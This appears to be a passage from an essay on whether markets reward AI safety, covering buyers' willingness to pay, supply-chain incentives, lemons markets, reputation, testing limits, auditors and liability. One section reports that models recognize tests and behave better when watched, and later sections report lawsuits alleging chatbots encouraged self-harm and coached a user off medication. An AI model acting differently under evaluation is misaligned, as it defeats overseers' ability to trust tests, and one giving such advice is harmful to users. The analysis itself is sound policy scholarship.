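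OpenAI did make ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting users choose a friendlier personality. For this product, at least, the company's managers believed that safety was losing them customers.

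OpenAI has not always given in to its customers. In January 2026 it said it would retire GPT-4o the following month, despite protests from users who found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the old model each day, perhaps 100,000 people. Resisting a group that small is much easier than resisting a preference that most customers share.

### What buyers say they would pay

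Few studies seem to have directly measured how much people would pay for a safer AI system. The closest evidence concerns trust and privacy. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed what people would pay for AI agents in different areas of life. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for physical health and $2 for mental health. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay, but among those who would pay, trust was not significantly associated with the amount. If trust itself causes people to buy, a developer with a reputation for safety would gain customers but might not be able to charge them more.

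*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) uses a better method for measuring how much buyers would pay for a single feature. Each participant chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The researchers varied the price and three privacy features independently, so they could calculate what each feature was worth to participants in dollars. Participants would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. The same method could measure demand for a safeguard that protects other people.

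In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalized AI service tended to bid too much. This is good evidence that people will pay for protection when they know it works. The paper notes that real labels may be less convincing than a guarantee. The label and all three privacy features protect the person who pays, so the results don't measure what buyers would spend to prevent harm to others.

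### Demand that passes through other companies

Many people use AI through a company that has built a product on another company's model, so the demand for safety reaches the model's developer indirectly. In Tsoy's account of travel agencies and their chatbots, for example, the developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates its fees with the agencies, which add their own training and compete for customers.

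The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit because each counts the sales it takes from its rivals as a gain, while for the industry as a whole these sales cancel out. Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm's incentive to reduce its costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of firms and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a *γ* of one half, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, each firm's product ends up with about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximize joint profit.

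More competition doesn't always increase safety, however, because each additional firm takes sales from the others and so reduces what they can gain from making their own products safer. Joint profit is also a low standard. Tsoy finds that firms can also spend more than the level that would maximize the sum of profits and consumers' gains, if there are enough firms and their products are similar enough. But this sum omits the harm that consumers suffer in accidents. An appendix includes that harm but not harm to outsiders, so firms could spend "too much" by all of these standards and still too little for society.

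The provider has the opposite problem, because its fees recover only part of the benefit of its safety training. Suppose it charges subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as the firms, so it keeps half the gain. Suppose also that it must quadruple its training to double the benefit to them. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the provider will do only about a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the final products are just as safe but cost more to make safe. If the firms do no training themselves, any shortfall by the provider leaves customers with less safe products.

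Competition between providers doesn't solve this. In an informal extension of the model to several providers, Tsoy finds that fees fall but safety spending stays the same. Tsoy assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use and become steadily rarer with more training data. These assumptions suit toxic language or bad advice better than the catastrophes that the model excludes.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a market where one company develops a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a specialized use, such as in hospitals. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In this market, a low minimum safety standard for the specialist's product can make that product less safe than it would be with no standard.

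The table shows their simplest example, in which the companies share revenue equally and have the same costs. Each company's profit from safety is half the safety of the finished product, minus the square of its own contribution. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
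|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the product's safety reaches 0.5. A minimum of 0.4 lowers it by a fifth, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 without any help, so it stops contributing and saves money, and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A minimum of 0.6 raises it, although the specialist then loses money on safety and stays in business only because of what it earns from the product's performance.

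Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable rules for both companies can raise the profits of both. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns more than it would without a rule. Neither company would make the extra effort alone, because it would pay the full cost and receive only half of the revenue. So even if buyers reward safety, the companies in a supply chain can provide less of it than would maximize their combined profit.

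Weak rules do no such damage in Tsoy's model. Tsoy notes that Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and don't directly model competition or bargaining between the companies. The assumption about costs seems to matter most. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the specialist's first safety improvements cost little no matter how safe the model already is, so without a rule the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what the developer does. If the developer contributes less, the product is less safe and both companies lose revenue, which gives the developer a reason not to cut back. A minimum standard removes that reason because the specialist has to make up the difference.

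In Tsoy's model, each improvement is harder than the last, no matter which company made the earlier ones. The specialist therefore adds training until the product reaches the level that suits it, filling any gap the developer leaves, so a minimum below that level changes nothing. The assumption that improvements get harder seems more realistic for faults that either company can fix, since the easiest would normally be fixed first. If only the developer can make a model safe, for example because the specialist can't retrain it, the specialist can't fill the gap as either economic model describes.

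## Whether buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one

Buyers who would pay for a safer AI system still have to work out which system is safer. How hard this is depends on when a product's qualities become visible. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of tinned tuna, which show only in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Many car repairs have credence qualities, because the owner may never learn whether the garage replaced a part that still worked.

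An AI system has qualities of all three kinds.

| Quality of the system | When a buyer can judge it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price, speed, refusal of a particular request | Before purchase | A short trial shows them |
| Mistakes in everyday work, crude flattery | After some use | They are frequent, and the user sees them |
| Security holes in code that the system writes | Often never | The program runs normally until someone attacks it |
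| What happens to private conversations | Often never | The user can't see where the data goes |
| Willingness to help a stranger build a weapon | Almost never | Honest customers don't ask, and others suffer the harm |
| Chance of a disastrous action by an agent | Almost never | It is too rare to show up in one customer's use |

The assumption that buyers can observe safety is therefore fairly reasonable for the top two rows but doubtful for the rest, which include the risks that worry critics most.

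Sellers of credence goods seem to exploit their customers' ignorance. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites a US government survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Doctors may avoid surgery for other reasons, so the Swiss figure is only suggestive.

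Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a market can still keep experts honest if customers are alike, if one expert can do both the diagnosis and the repair much more cheaply than two, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or rely on the law to protect them from receiving too little. A developer that skimps on testing resembles a doctor who gives too little treatment, but a patient can at least tell whether the illness has gone. If a carelessly tested AI system hasn't failed yet, its buyer sees nothing to distinguish it from a carefully tested one.

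### How unsafe products can drive out safe ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that a market can lose its good products when buyers can't recognize them. Its example was used cars, whose owners know much more about them than buyers do. The same reasoning applies to AI products, illustrated here using the proportions from Autor's (2004) lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*.

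Suppose buyers would pay $100 a month for an assistant from a careful developer and $50 for one from a careless developer. Each customer costs the careful developer $80 a month and the careless developer $40. Since buyers can't tell the two products apart, they pay the average value of what is on sale. If 30% of the products come from careless developers, the price is $85 and careful developers make a $5 profit per customer. At 40% the price is $80 and they break even. At 50% it is $75, so they lose money and leave the market. Buyers then know that every remaining product comes from a careless developer, and they pay no more than $50. Buyers and sellers are worse off overall, because each sale by a careful developer would have produced a combined gain of $20, compared with $10 for a sale by a careless one.

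A used car is good or bad before its owner decides to sell it, but a developer can choose to become careless. When 30% of products come from careless developers, a careful developer earns $5 per customer and a careless one earns $45. Any careful developer could earn the extra $40 by cutting its safety work, and its price wouldn't fall. The careless share will therefore probably rise above 30%.

When there are many levels of safety, the market can unravel completely. In a simple example, developers' spending on safety is spread evenly from $0 to $100 per customer, and each dollar is worth $1.50 to the buyer. Buyers can't tell which developers spend more on safety, so they pay every developer the same premium for it, on top of what they pay for the features they can see.

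| Safety premium | Developers that can afford their safety work | Their average spending | What that is worth to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | All of them | $50 | $75 |
| $75 | Those that spend up to $75 | $37.50 | $56.25 |
| $56.25 | Those that spend up to $56.25 | $28.13 | $42.19 |
| $42.19 | Those that spend up to $42.19 | $21.09 | $31.64 |

At a premium of *p*, the remaining developers spend an average of *p*/2 on safety, which is worth 0.75*p* to buyers. That is always less than the premium, so the premium keeps falling until it reaches zero. Developers still sell AI systems, but they can't charge extra for safety, and safety work is lost even though every dollar spent on it was worth more than a dollar to buyers.

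Akerlof chose used cars because they made his argument easy to follow, and he did not claim that the example was realistic. The example fits frontier AI developers badly in one respect, because they are few and famous, while a used-car seller is usually a stranger. Akerlof lists brand names, guarantees and licensing among the institutions that counteract buyers' uncertainty about quality. Customers who are disappointed by a brand can retaliate by buying less from the company in future.

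### When reputation is enough

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model when the fear of losing customers keeps a firm from cheating, without courts or regulators. They assume that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and stop buying from it. Even then, a firm keeps its promises only if it has profits to lose. A firm that sells at cost gains by cheating and loses nothing, so customers must pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money".

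In practice customers don't always find out. Let *q* be the probability that they do, and let *π* be the profit a careful firm earns per period. As in the release model, *δ* is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The firm's future profits are then worth

*δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + … = *δπ*/(1 − *δ*).

If skimping on safety saves the firm *s*, and customers who find out leave for good, the firm stays careful as long as

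*s* ≤ *qδπ*/(1 − *δ*).

The condition is the same for a firm that would skimp only once and for one that would continue until customers noticed.

With a profit of $10 million per period and a *δ* of 0.9, future profits are worth $90 million. If customers have an even chance of finding out that the firm cut safety, it will turn down savings from doing so of up to $45 million. If the chance is 2%, the limit is only $1.8 million. Reputation therefore gives firms a reason to prevent frequent failures that customers can trace to the product, such as the flattery of the GPT-4o update. It gives them only a weak reason to maintain a safeguard that fails once in several years, particularly if nobody connects the harm with the model.

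Some features of the AI industry raise these limits. Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm has more to lose. If profits grew by 5% per period, the limits would nearly double, to about $86 million and $3.4 million. A firm also has more to lose if it has made investments it can't resell. Much of the cost of training a model is such an investment, though a developer could still sell or rent out its computer chips. But customers may forgive a failure, and if only a fifth of them leave, the original limits fall to $9 million and $360,000.

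Price competition can weaken the effect of reputation by shrinking the profits a firm would lose if it were caught selling an unsafe system. If a firm could save $10 million by skimping on safety, with a 2% chance of being caught, it would need a profit of about $56 million per period to make the risk not worth taking. Klein and Leffler reply that sensible customers would distrust a price too low to keep the seller honest, so rivals would compete by investing in their brands rather than cutting prices. But this requires customers to know roughly what good quality costs to produce, and few buyers of AI know what adequate testing costs.

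Evidence from garages is more favorable to the market claim. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used the German automobile association's checks of garages and found that stronger competition lowered the incentive to overcharge. Financial trouble and low concern for reputation raised it, as the theory predicts. But drivers can ask a second garage for a price, and there is no equally simple way to get a second opinion on a rare fault in an AI model.

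### How much a clean record proves

A customer or tester who has never seen a system fail may conclude that it is safe. How far this is justified depends on the number of uses. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the probability that *n* independent uses all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. To establish with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

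Individual customers learn even less. Someone who uses an assistant ten times a day uses it 3,650 times a year. If one product fails once in 10,000 uses and another once in 100,000, about 69% of people who use the first product this often will go a year without a failure, compared with 96% for the second.

Customers could do much better by pooling what they know. A thousand such users would see about 365 failures a year with the worse product and about 37 with the better one, so anyone who collected their reports could easily tell the products apart. Reviews and public incident records could let buyers compare products on fairly rare failures, as long as users notice and report them, but not on the risk of a disaster that might happen once.

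Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so if the fleet caused none, the company could show in about two months that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of these cars before the public used them, and recommended developing other methods,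 such as simulation.

Testers of AI systems can also use better methods, such as red-teaming, than waiting for random failures. If a red team's requests were 100 times as likely to cause a failure as ordinary ones, testers could infer from 3,000 tests without a failure that the failure rate in ordinary use is at most about one in 100,000. But nobody knows the actual multiplier, and it may be small for failures the testers haven't thought of.

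### Models that recognize a test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that a system behaves in a test as it does in real use, which has become harder to assume for the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Developers and outside testers have found models that note in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and in some experiments models behaved better when they treated the situation as a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training can reward good behavior in situations that resemble tests without producing the same behavior elsewhere.

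A clean test record is much less informative if the model recognizes even some of the tests as tests. If it recognizes nine in ten of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behavior in real use. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean record then rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model recognizes every test, the record places no limit on the failure rate in real use.

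Testers can build scenarios from real conversations, which makes the tests harder to tell from ordinary use. They can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. When a model recognizes a test, this also lowers *β*, the test's detection rate in the release model, possibly so far that testing isn't worth the delay.

### Disclosure and ratings

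Companies with good products have a reason to prove it, and Autor shows that this can reverse Akerlof's result. In the example with many grades of safety, suppose that each developer could prove its spending at no cost. The most careful developers would do so to earn a higher premium. Buyers would then expect less of the developers that stayed silent, so the best of those would provide proof as well, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain. If proof cost $5 per customer, developers that spent less than $10 on safety wouldn't find it worthwhile, but the others would.

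Buyers' ability to tell a safe system from an unsafe one depends on proof that a careless company can't imitate. Developers publish reports on their models' safety tests, and these help experts. But a company that ran easy tests can publish an equally reassuring report. A large business customer may be able to repeat some of the tests, but most buyers have to trust the report.

A rating by an independent inspector is easier to use. In 1998, Los Angeles County began to give restaurants hygiene grades, which many had to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. It also compared cities in the county that made displaying the grades compulsory with those that left it voluntary, and used the rest of California as a comparison for illness. Inspection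 scores rose, and revenue increased by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

The result for illness has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Hospital admissions then fell in neighboring counties too, which hadn't changed their grading. The earlier study is still evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, but no longer good evidence that the grades made people healthier.

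Safety ratings could help buyers compare AI systems on common failures that hurt the buyer, as crash-test ratings do for cars. A restaurant inspector can find a warm refrigerator in one visit, but a similarly brief test of an AI system would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Ratings also protect third parties only if buyers care about harm to others. And when ratings affect sales, developers have a reason to train their models for the test, which may improve the rating more than the product.

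### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor can examine records and models that customers never see. Lawmakers have begun to require such audits of AI developers, as Illinois did in 2026 with SB 315. A legal duty prevents a careless developer from refusing an audit. But audit quality is also a credence quality, because a thorough auditor and a lazy one can both report that they found no problems.

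If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

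An auditor's own reputation offers some protection, but only under the same condition as a firm's. An auditor that earns $10 million a year and has a 2% chance of exposure will cut corners if that saves it $1.8 million or more. Rare faults therefore weaken an auditor's incentive to be careful, as they do a developer's.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a system of licensed private regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one, but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient. The regulators are meant to compete on price and convenience but not on leniency, because a regulator could lose its license if its clients missed the government's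 targets. Hadfield and Clark hope the fees will attract investment in better testing methods, which they think governments are badly placed to develop.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collude with the companies that pay them. If only two or three companies build a certain type of AI, there may be too little business to support several regulators, which is a serious difficulty for frontier models. Government oversight might also be weak. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded by law from liability for their errors. They also describe how underfunded officials relied too heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft before the 737 MAX crashes.

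The proposal is most convincing where the government can measure results. Officials can compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators and revoke the license of the regulator with the worst record. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group should judge whether a regulator's methods justify "high confidence" in the model's safety. That may be the best available option, but it relies on expert opinion instead of measured results, and the experts have as little evidence about rare failures as everyone else.

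Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study how a government should reward these private regulators. In their model, AI companies see how thorough a regulator is before they decide how careful to be, and companies and regulators gradually adopt the most profitable strategies. A flat payment to every regulator doesn't encourage thoroughness, because a lazy regulator receives it too. A bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches also fails, because if thorough regulators persuade companies to behave safely, the regulators have nobody left to catch and can no longer cover the cost of good testing.

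Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behavior they should have detected. Suppose the payment is $3 million per client and thorough testing costs $1 million. A thorough regulator with a safe client keeps $2 million. A lazy one with an unsafe client keeps the full $3 million if the government doesn't notice, and nothing if it does. Thoroughness pays better only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures that lazy regulators miss. A government might manage that for errors that appear every week, but it would usually pay the lazy regulator in full for a fault that appears once in ten years.

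## Whether the cost of harm returns to the developer

Even if buyers couldn't judge safety at all, a developer that had to pay for the harm it caused, including harm to strangers, would have a reason to prevent it whenever prevention cost less. The threat of lost sales rarely has this effect when the victims aren't customers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that a pizza parlor would lose business if its pizzas poisoned customers, but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion. Fuel prices also affect revenue, so some customers may have left, but the figures show no clear sign of a boycott. Whether a developer pays for harm to third parties therefore depends mainly on the law.

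Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows when the law gives a firm the right incentive. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The victims sue with probability *q*, and the firm can pay no more than its assets *y*. It therefore minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society would count all of *h*, and the firm does the same if victims always sue and it can always pay. Otherwise the firm counts only a fraction of the harm, *q* · min(*h*, *y*)/*h*, which is the legal part of the share *s* in the earlier example of months of testing. The table gives this fraction for some imaginary harms caused by a developer worth $100 billion, assuming that victims who sue always win.

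| Harm | Size | Chance that victims sue | Share the developer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice injures a user, who has kept the conversation | $10 million | 50% | 50% |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, who never learn why | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Unidentified criminals use a model to attack hospitals | $2 billion | 5% | 5% |
| A model causes a catastrophe | $1 trillion | 100% | 10% |

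In the earlier example, a developer did no testing unless it paid for more than a quarter of the harm. The case of the injured chatbot user is the only one in which it would pay that much and therefore test.

Developers escape liability for diffuse harm because each victim loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action can combine small claims, but only if victims know they have a claim. Delay makes compensation harder to get, since records disappear, legal deadlines pass and the company may have closed. Shavell gives health and environmental risks as the typical cases in which victims can't trace harm to its source.

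When a user deliberately causes harm, a court has to decide whether the developer shares the blame. Courts often hold only the criminal responsible, even though the criminal usually can't pay, unless the company should have foreseen the crime and failed to take reasonable precautions. But charging the developer for every misuse would also have drawbacks, because the ideal liability is less than the full harm when buyers receive much of the benefit.

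### Liability or regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four things: whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while the state should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In the case of frontier AI, developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability, but nobody could pay for the worst harms, which favors regulation.

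His 1983 model makes the trade-off precise. In a small example, an accident at developer A would do $100 million of harm, and one at developer B would do $900 million. A developer that spends *x* million dollars on care has a 1/*x* chance of an accident. The regulator knows both amounts but can't tell which developer is which, so it has to set one standard for both. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the total includes the cost of care and the expected harm.

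| Policy | Care by A | Care by B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Regulation alone | 22.4 | 22.4 | 89.4 |
| Liability alone, 64% chance of a suit | 8 | 24 | 82 |
| Both, 64% chance of a suit | 10 | 24 | 81.5 |
| Liability alone, 25% chance of a suit | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Both, 25% chance of a suit | 22.4 | 22.4 | 89.4 |

If victims sue 64% of the time, liability works better than regulation because each developer adjusts its care to its own risk. A minimum standard still helps a little, but it can be less than half as strict as it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous developer do more than the minimum. If victims sue only 25% of the time, the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability, and lawsuits add nothing because neither developer would exceed that standard.

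Even full liability fails when firms underestimate a danger. Shavell shows that a standard can correct this if the regulator understands the danger better than the firms do. A government might have this advantage if its intelligence agencies knew more than developers about who was trying to misuse the developers' models.

The market claim assumes no safety rules written for AI, so it corresponds to the rows with liability alone. In those rows, the claim holds up well for harms that victims can trace and poorly for other harms.

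### When the harm is larger than the firm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes firms that can't pay for the harm they do. Such a firm can lose only what it owns, so it takes too little care and engages in risky activities too often.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, five times its cost. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so the precaution is worth only $0.5 billion to it. The developer declines, even if victims of a catastrophe would be certain to sue and win.

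A developer worth more than $200 billion would pay for the precaution. A high share price therefore strengthens the incentive to take care, because the owners would lose that value in a catastrophe whether or not the victims could collect it. If the precaution cost $4 billion, it would still be worthwhile for society, but only a developer worth more than $800 billion would pay for it.

These figures assume strict liability. Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would treat the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care, the developer in the example, worth $100 billion, would face a 1% chance of losing everything if it skipped the precaution. That is an expected loss of $1 billion, so the developer would be indifferent, and any larger one would take the precaution. This works only if the court knows afterwards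 which precautions were reasonable and managers expect that it will.

Under either rule, the developer might still build the system even if its expected harm exceeds its benefits. With the precaution in place, the expected harm is $5 billion, of which the developer counts $0.5 billion under strict liability and none under negligence.

### Insurance and larger penalties

Insurance could make the developer pay for more of the harm, but the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. If the 1% chance were annual, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover, without the precaution, would be $10 billion a year. The developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that a firm in this position buys no cover if it cares only about its average profit.

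If the law required full cover and insurers could see whether the developer had taken the precaution, taking it would cut the premium from $10 billion to $5 billion. The developer would then spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion. The cover wouldn't have to reach $1 trillion, since anything above $100 billion, added to the company's own assets, would be enough to justify the precaution.

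But if insurers couldn't see the precaution, the premium would be the same whether or not the developer took it. A fully insured developer would then have no reason to take any care, which is worse than having no insurance. Shavell's example is a power company with a nuclear plant, whose insurer can check that safety devices are in place but not how well the company trains its operators. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer restricts access to its models, but would struggle to judge whether training had produced a model that behaves well when it isn't monitored. Boiler insurers had an easier task because their inspectors could examine the boiler.

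The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may exclude firms that ought to be allowed to operate. In the example, a minimum of $200 billion would solve the precaution problem, but only by limiting the industry to a few very large firms. Shavell (1986) also considers making parent companies or other connected parties liable, which helps if they have their own money at stake and can control the firm. Another option he considers is criminal penalties, which can deter managers even when the threat of losing the company's assets no longer does. A tax on expected harm would collect the money before any disaster, but someone would have to estimate the harm in advance.

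The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. When a system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of a much worse one, the court would add the expected cost of the larger harm to the award. In the example, the harm beyond the developer's assets is $900 billion, so a 1% chance of it has an expected cost of $9 billion. Suppose the same carelessness has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, and the precaution halves that chance too. Punitive damages of $45 billion for a near miss would have an expected cost of $9 billion without the precaution and $4.5 billion with it. Including the $0.5 billion saving from before, the precaution would save the developer $5 billion, which equals its benefit to society.

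The proposal works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were only 5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company is worth. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, the award would normally have to stay below $1 billion, too little to change the developer's decision. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

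Polinsky and Shavell instead argue that liability often matters less than its supporters think. They say customers and regulators already make widely sold products such as cars and medicines fairly safe, so lawsuits can add only a little. Researchers have studied several widely sold products and found no measurable increase in safety from liability. Each dollar that reaches a victim also costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell would consider limiting or abolishing product liability for many such products, as Congress has partly done for small aircraft and vaccines.

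This is a serious argument against relying on the courts, but it only partly supports the claim that markets will find the right level of safety. It depends on regulation as well as market forces, and on customers knowing the risks. Polinsky and Shavell also say that the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms people who aren't its customers, because without liability the product's price doesn't reflect the damage and customers buy too much of it.

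### What has come back to developers so far

Most lawsuits over physical harm from chatbots concern harm to users. A mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her suit to proceed and treated the app as a product for her product liability claims. That October the company announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms.

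OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide. State attorneys general were also pressing chatbot companies to protect children, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

More suits followed. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reported one in June, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim by a user who survived. In October 2026 the campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that the company alerted no one. Besides damages,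 they want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that the product is safe. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states have also sued over harm to ChatGPT's users.

The case in that headline shows how difficult such claims can be, even with a detailed record. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed the plan for stopping it and encouraged her to hide this from her doctor. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) says her chats contain at least 158 expressions of concern about the plan. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes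 UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) explains that neither this finding nor the low level of the drug in her blood establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible. No court had ruled on the allegations by late October.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after her estimated date of death and more than eight months before her parents sued, so their suit can't explain the withdrawal, although earlier suits over the same model may have contributed. Customers' choices also seem unlikely to have protected her, since she was a heavy user. The complaint says she sent 10,761 messages in September 2025 alone.

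Her parents' lawyers point to a contrast in OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. This may be because copyright owners are well organized and have clear legal rights. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case concerned how the company acquired the books, not what its models wrote, but it showed developers that copyright claims can be expensive. Developers also have good reason to be more flexible about medical questions, since a chatbot that refused them all would be much less useful.

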